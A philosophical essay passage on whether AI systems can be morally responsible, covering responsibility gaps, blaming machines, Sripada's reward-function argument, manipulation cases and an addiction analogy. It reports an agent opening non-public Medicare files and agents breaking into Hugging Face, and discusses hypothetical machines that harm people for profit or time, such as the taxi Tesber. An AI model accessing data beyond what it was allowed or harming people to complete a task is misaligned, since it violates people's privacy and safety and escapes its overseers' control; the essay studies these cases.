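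Companies also own things, so courts can make them pay. List suggests that assets, financial guarantees or insurance could let a machine or its legal representative pay fines and compensation. Compensation would help the victim whatever the machine was like. A fine is also meant to change behaviour, and whether it did would depend on what the machine wanted. Tesber would respond very well to fines because it wants profit, even though it has the least concern of any of the machines for the man it ran over.

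### If the machine can't answer, who does?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that accounts of responsibility usually describe humans whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences. Machines that learn don't fit this description, because nobody specifies in advance what they will do. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this creates a *responsibility gap*, where nobody is responsible for what a machine does if the machine itself isn't. We can fairly blame people only for what they can control, and the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control its behaviour.

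Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose its targets in ways they couldn't foresee. The commanding officer didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. Sparrow thinks we can't hold the machine responsible, because holding something responsible means being able to punish it, and a machine can't suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains that the argument concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values, so a cruise missile isn't autonomous enough to count.

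Contrary to the argument, people can be to blame for what a machine does even if they couldn't predict its particular actions. If a company knows that its taxis injure someone on one trip in 10,000, it can expect about 100 injuries in a million trips, although it can't predict any particular one. We can blame it for sending out the taxis if that risk was too high, just as we can blame someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground without knowing which child it will bite. If the company took every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true of many accidents that involve no learning machine.

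Several philosophers deny that there is a troubling responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm argues that people usually work with machines of this kind, setting their goals and supervising them, so we can hold the supervisors responsible. Tigard thinks that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. John Danaher accepts that there are gaps but thinks that some are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person from making it. Kiener proposes that somebody can close a gap by voluntarily taking responsibility, and with it the duty to explain and justify what happened.

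Sparrow and Kiener mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow mainly asks whom we could punish, while Kiener asks who must explain. A company might owe an explanation for an outcome without deserving punishment for it, so settling who must explain may not settle whom we could punish.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, and in October the company answered for it at an Australian parliamentary hearing. There was no gap in Kiener's sense, because the company accepted the task of explaining. Whether it was also to blame depends on what it could have foreseen and prevented. If the agent opened the files after July, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company already had a clear warning. If it opened them earlier, OpenAI could more reasonably say it was surprised, although any company that lets an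 agent explore the internet can expect it to find files it shouldn't open.

To decide whether the agent was blameworthy too, we would need to know whether it represented the files as private and whether other people's privacy could have stopped it from opening them. We can't tell either from the fact that it opened them. It might have recognised that they were private and opened them anyway because they were useful for its task, which would make it more like Tesber. Or it might have treated them like any other page, which would make it like the cart running over a finger.

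Altehenger and Menges argue that there can be a point in blaming a machine even if it isn't blameworthy. Blame can't serve as retribution, they say, because retribution has to harm its target, and it is hard to see how blame could harm a system that feels nothing. There is also no reason to think that machines generally want to avoid blame, as people do. But Altehenger and colleagues mention three uses of blame that don't require the machine to suffer or reply. People can condemn what Tesber did to protest against it, to show that they are committed to protecting human life, and to start a conversation with each other about how taxis should behave.

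Altehenger and colleagues argue that even if blame is useful in these ways, it still matters whether the machine deserves it, because a response can be justified on the whole and still have something wrong with it. It may be wise to laugh at your employer's joke, but if the joke isn't funny, your amusement is out of place. Similarly, calling Tesber ruthless would be inaccurate if it had no will that could be ruthless, however much good it did to say so.

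Véliz worries that blaming machines will let people escape blame and make developers more reckless. Two parties can share the blame for one harm, so this worry doesn't show that machines can't be blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues say their view leaves room for blaming Tesber's designers. The worry is still a good reason to be careful about who benefits when somebody blames a machine. If OpenAI had told the hearing that its agent was reckless, this might have been true, but the company would still have had to explain how it tested the agent and why nothing stopped the agent from reaching the files.

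## Can a system be blamed for choices that follow from a reward function it did not choose?

Suppose that Tesber, the taxi that ran over a man to save time, cared only about profit because its designers rewarded it for nothing else. Even if it knew that the man was alive and would die, some people would hesitate to blame it, since it did not choose its reward function. In May 2026, at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Sripada presented a general argument based on this hesitation. He concludes that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly morally responsible, meaning that it would never be appropriate to praise, blame or punish such an agent for what it does.

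### Cheese and grapes

Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent may still get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which action leads where. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. In Sripada's words, it cannot "knowingly and competently" choose grapes. If its reward function favoured something bad over something good, it would be equally unable to choose the good.

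The agent can't change its reward function by learning, either. Learning changes its policy and its value estimates so that it earns more reward, as measured by the reward function it already has. Suppose the agent considered swapping its two rewards, so that grapes earned 10. By its present standard, a life spent eating grapes earns nothing, so it would rate the swap very poorly. Sripada points out that all machine learning works like this, because training adjusts a system to meet some criterion of success and does not adjust the criterion.

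The argument then has three steps:

1. An agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently choose good actions over bad ones.
2. It cannot change its reward function by learning.
3. An agent in this position is not morally responsible for its bad actions.

Sripada offers the third step as an intuition.

### Two older arguments

Some philosophers have long argued that nobody is responsible for anything. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument begins from determinism, the view that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. You have no control over the past or the laws, so if they imply that you will raise your hand now, you aren't responsible for raising it. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument doesn't assume determinism. It holds that you are responsible for acting on a desire only if you are responsible for having that desire. You would then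 have to be responsible for whatever led you to have it, and so on without end.

Sripada's argument doesn't depend on determinism, since a learner in a world full of chance would still get its aims from its reward function. He also says it avoids Strawson's claim that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the preferences behind it, but this is less clear. If an agent could change its reward function, it would have to do so by some further standard, and Sripada would object that the agent hadn't chosen that standard either. This closely resembles Strawson's regress, with reward functions in place of desires. Anyone who thinks Strawson asks for an impossible kind of self-creation can make the same complaint about Sripada.

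### Five attempts to escape

The cheese agent lives in a toy world with a handful of situations. Sripada argues that a larger world would not by itself free the agent, and he is right that an agent with more room to plan will only find better ways to get cheese. But he also describes a process of attachment that complicates this. A boy who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends isn't born wanting the Detroit Lions to win, but he may come to care about the team, and its wins then reward him. Sripada says only the basis for such attachments is fixed in advance. The same liking for company might attach another boy to a street gang or a lifeboat crew. If he later moved away from the gang because he knew he would come to care about other people, he would be changing what rewards him, although his reasons for moving would have to come from something he already cared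 about.

Sripada rightly says that adding randomness makes the agent less predictable but doesn't solve the problem. If the agent has learned to prefer cheese but is made to choose grapes at random 10 per cent of the time, it doesn't choose them because it finds anything good about them. But if cheese and grapes both earn 10, the agent can knowingly and competently choose either, so the argument applies only where the reward function ranks one option above the other.

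Designers could also let the agent choose among several reward functions by scoring them with a higher-order function. Sripada replies that the higher-order function would be fixed in advance and would limit which of the others the agent could knowingly and competently select. This reply succeeds because, however many levels designers add, the function at the top is still fixed in advance.

A subtler proposal is to reward the agent for a *formal* aim, such as doing whatever morality requires, and let it work out what that is. The agent might start with the principle of deceiving people whenever it gains by doing so. It then asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally will that everyone act on this principle, finds that it couldn't, and gives the principle up. Sripada answers that an agent might instead start with the "devilish" formal aim of doing whatever its selfish interests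 require. That agent could go through the same reasoning, but the principle it arrived at would not motivate it.

That is true of the devilish agent, but it doesn't show that the moral agent is stuck, since the moral agent can discover that its principles are wrong and act on that. Sripada could say that the moral agent deserves no credit because it couldn't knowingly and competently have done wrong. But Susan Wolf has argued that praise and blame differ. Someone so honest that she cannot bring herself to cheat may deserve praise for her honesty, whereas someone who cannot see any reason not to cheat may deserve no blame. If Wolf is right, Sripada's argument could excuse reward learners with bad aims without denying credit to those with good ones.

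The last escape is an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which people start with different degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. One person gives the higher figure a 10 per cent chance of being right, and another gives it 90 per cent. After seeing seven heads in ten tosses, they should give it about 97 and 99.96 per cent respectively. Their starting beliefs now hardly matter, and perhaps a reward learner's starting aims would matter just as little after enough experience.

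Sripada replies that degrees of belief correspond to the agent's value estimates, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the rule for scoring beliefs, such as the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between a forecast and the result. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and lower is better. Evidence improves people's forecasts but doesn't change the scoring rule. This reply defeats the analogy as it stands. The analogy would fit better if a learner treated reward as evidence of what is worth pursuing, as de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward*, though Sripada could still ask where the learner's idea of worth came from.

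### What limits the choice

Sripada assumes that an agent acting knowingly and competently will pursue whatever its reward function ranks highest. The CoinRun system is evidence against this, because it ran skilfully past the coins it had been rewarded for reaching. Sripada could reply that it acted in ignorance because its estimates were wrong about the new levels. That would fit a system that was looking for coins in the wrong place, but this one doesn't seem to have been looking for coins at all, since a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to its estimates.

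The CoinRun system didn't choose to run right, either, so Sripada could restate his argument in terms of whatever aims training leaves in a system. But his first two steps would then be about different things. The aims that limit the system's choices are in its weights, and further training could change them. The system cannot change its reward function by learning, but that function no longer affects what it does once engineers freeze the weights. The argument works better for a learner that uses its rewards whenever it chooses, like the model-based robot that fetched coffee. That robot's reward table determines where it goes, and its planning cannot change the table.

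More generally, *Locating values in the space of possibilities* opposes views that identify an agent's values closely with features of its reward system. It locates values in how an agent divides up possibilities, and examines how an agent can learn them from experience. For example, two people might enjoy teasing a friend equally, but only one has learned to distinguish jokes the friend enjoys from jokes he puts up with. The two could then behave quite differently. Sripada could reply that the distinction affects what someone does only if they already care about the friend's enjoyment, which again depends on what rewards them.

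Sripada uses "competently" to mean without mistakes, as judged by the reward function. His claim that the agent can't competently choose grapes therefore means that choosing grapes would be a mistake under a reward function that favours cheese. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the agent is unable to choose grapes. Similarly, if competence at chess means playing to win, a player can't competently lose on purpose, but she can still do it, for instance to cheer up her nephew.

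Sripada would presumably say that her nephew's happiness also rewards her, so she made no mistake by her full standard. But if we credit people with whatever reward function would favour what they did, the claim that they can't act against it becomes empty. The claim needs an independent way to tell what the reward function is. We have one for a machine whose designers wrote the function down, but it is much harder to find one for a person.

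People also blame each other for actions that are mistakes by the agent's own standard. A man who has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital stays in bed, although he cares more about the neighbour than about another hour in bed. In Sripada's sense he acts incompetently, but few would excuse him for that reason. If people can be to blame for such mistakes, it isn't obvious why a good alternative should count as open to an agent only if choosing it would not be a mistake by the agent's own standard.

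### Blame without alternatives

Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, will question the third step. Many of them deny that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

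Sripada could accept this verdict, because Black plays no part in what Jones does, whereas the reward function explains what the cheese agent does. So the compatibilist has to add that acting from one's deepest aims is no excuse, even if those aims rule out every other action. This is plausible for people, since we don't excuse a cruel man just because his cruelty kept him from being kind. It also suits the milder kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues have in mind, since Tesber could be ruthless without having chosen to care only about profit.

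Some compatibilists say instead that a machine might have real alternatives. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between possibilities, not whether its algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour is unpredictable. If the best explanation of Tesber's driving is that it considered stopping and rejected the idea, then stopping may have been one of its options in List's sense. Sripada would answer that Tesber could not have taken that option without a change in its aims or circumstances.

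Not everyone shares the intuition behind the third step, either. John Turri reports five experiments on whether people ordinarily see determinism as a threat to responsibility. Participants tended to be compatibilists, judging that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world. This is only indirect evidence against Sripada, because having a fixed reward function is different from living in a deterministic world.

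### Plum, Beth and the engineered robot

A reward function chosen by somebody else may seem more troubling than one nobody chose. Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument uses this intuition. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, knowing that this would lead him to kill White. In the third, a strict upbringing produced the same character, and in the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. It can't matter, for instance, whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing. He concludes that nobody is responsible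 if determinism is true.

There are two kinds of reply to the manipulation argument. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes the "hard line" and resists the intuition that a radically manipulated agent isn't free and responsible. A "soft-line" reply accepts that a manipulated Plum isn't responsible but looks for a difference between him and ordinary people. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a soft-line reply to the first case only, arguing that direct control interferes with Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. A trained machine is more like the Plum whom scientists programmed at the start of his life, because its designers needn't intervene in its later choices, so this reply doesn't help us decide whether to blame it.

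Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that a robot cannot be responsible because of the way it acquired its aims. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, so their dean hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Afterwards, Beth works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. Mele holds that Ann governs herself and Beth does not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, he concludes that self-government must depend partly on a person's history.

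A robot can learn a great deal for itself, but Hakli and Mäkelä point out that it needs some objective to begin with, such as a reward function, or it would have no motive even to learn. They call this objective "practically unsheddable", meaning that the robot cannot bring about conditions that would let it get rid of the objective. Because the robot didn't arrange to have the objective either, they count it as compelled, and so conclude that the robot isn't responsible for actions rooted in the objective.

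Beth's case differs from the robot's, however, because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had. Mele says an agent can also have compelled attitudes from the moment of its creation, which helps Hakli and Mäkelä. But *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on designed agents, shows that he doesn't draw their conclusion about every designed agent. In another of his examples, the goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will make a particular decision after careful thought. Mele says compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, because his origin doesn't differ in any important way from an ordinary one in a deterministic universe. John Martin Fischer agrees about Ernie, although he thinks brainwashing an adult removes responsibility.

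### Evolution and upbringing

Humans didn't choose their first desires either, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that people can outgrow what others put into them. They describe a tyrannical soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly all his values and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt we can even imagine a robot changing in this way.

But the mercenary's discomfort may have come from a dislike of suffering that he had never chosen and couldn't have shed. If so, he corrected his learned values by a standard he didn't choose, and a reward learner can do that too. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compelled attitude needn't be another agent. Evolution could then compel people's attitudes as effectively as engineers compel a robot's, and it is hard to see why only the robot is excused.

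*Artificial Moral Agency* tries to restore the difference by arguing that you aren't responsible for an action if its *causal source* is something another agent did. Drawing on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, it defines the causal source as the cause most strongly and reliably connected with the action. Most people pass this test, because a couple's decision to have a child doesn't reliably produce any particular character in the child, and evolution isn't an agent. Most designed machines fail, but one could pass if evolutionary or random processes had shaped its aims so that its designers' actions were not the causal source of what it did.

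If Beth instead acquired Ann's values by walking through a freak electrical field, with no dean or brainwashers involved, the thesis accepts that she would still govern herself. This is odd, because the result for her is exactly the same. People may react differently to the two stories simply because the dean gives them somebody else to blame, but blaming him doesn't require excusing Beth. The test is also hard to apply to systems like the one trained on CoinRun. Its designers didn't intend it to ignore coins, but they put every training coin at the end of the level, and on this account even an unintended influence can remove responsibility.

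*Designing responsible agents* concludes that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, but that some theories constrain their design more severely. This seems right for theories that base responsibility on what an agent is like now. Theories that consider an agent's history are harder for a designed agent to satisfy, and how much harder depends on which histories they count as undermining responsibility.

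Sripada accepts that if people are reward learners, none of us is truly responsible. He thinks it plausible that we are such learners, though he calls it an open empirical question. Many people will take this implication as a reason to reject his third step, because they are more certain that some swindlers deserve blame than they are about the cheese agent. But that response works only if people learn all their aims from reward. If, as Richard Holton suggested, people also have desires that come from judging what would be best, however unrewarding it is, Sripada's argument might excuse machines but not us.

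### The addict's excuse

In addiction, the reward system seems to mislead a person. Montague (2014), in *The Freedom to Choose and Drug Addiction*, explains addiction by a special kind of reward prediction error. Suppose, for illustration, that a dose of a drug gives a reward of 3, but its chemical effect keeps the error at 1 or more, however high the prediction gets. If each error moves the prediction by a tenth of its size, a hundred doses will raise the prediction from 3 to at least 13. If the prediction for an ordinary food with a reward of 3 were 13, the error would be −10 and the prediction would fall.

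Arpaly and Schroeder partially excuse the addict because of this gap. In this example, the desire for the drug has a force of 3, matching the reward received. The other 10 is extra force, which they describe, in a passage that Pober quotes, as "added to the force that is proper to the intrinsic desire". If the parent who leaves infants in a freezing car to take cocaine has a concern for them with a force of 8, he wants them to be safe more than he wants the drug, but the inflated prediction outweighs his concern. A parent who left them for a football match because of an undistorted desire of 13 would care more about football than about the infants, which is worse.

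On Pober's theory, the addict's desire for the drug also has a strength of 13, so this difference between the parents disappears. He takes no position on whether Arpaly and Schroeder are right to judge people by their desires. One could still argue that a chemical gave the addict this desire much as the brainwashers gave Beth hers, though few drugs addict people who have never chosen to use them. Impaired control is another possible excuse, and it doesn't depend on whether desires are predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, the hallmark of impaired control is that a person sincerely aims to cut down or quit but cannot get themselves to do it.

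Machines can have distorted predictions without any drug. Some learners estimate the value of each available action and take the highest estimate as the value of the situation. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and random errors scatter the estimates evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.8 on average, so the learner will tend to overrate the situation. More experience usually corrects such errors, but freezing the weights would preserve them.

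Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 3 for arriving early and −5 for knocking somebody over. It can wait for a crowd to pass, which earns 0, or push through, which is certain to knock one person down. With accurate estimates, pushing through is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot waits. If engineers stopped its learning while its estimate for arriving early was 9, it would value pushing through at 9 − 5 = 4 and push through. Assuming the robot has desires at all, it would then have the addict's excuse on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory but not on Pober's.

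Impaired control wouldn't excuse the robot, because it has no aim of resisting its own estimates. A language agent whose written plan told it to leave a file alone, but which kept opening the file out of habit, would be more like an addict who is trying to quit. Sripada would presumably excuse the robot for a different reason, since it doesn't act knowingly if its value estimates are inaccurate. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have known better. If the robot had a record of a thousand early deliveries that each earned 3, and could check its estimate of 9 against that record, its failure to do so would be a fault in how it made decisions. If nothing in it could make the comparison, the engineers who froze it should have done so.
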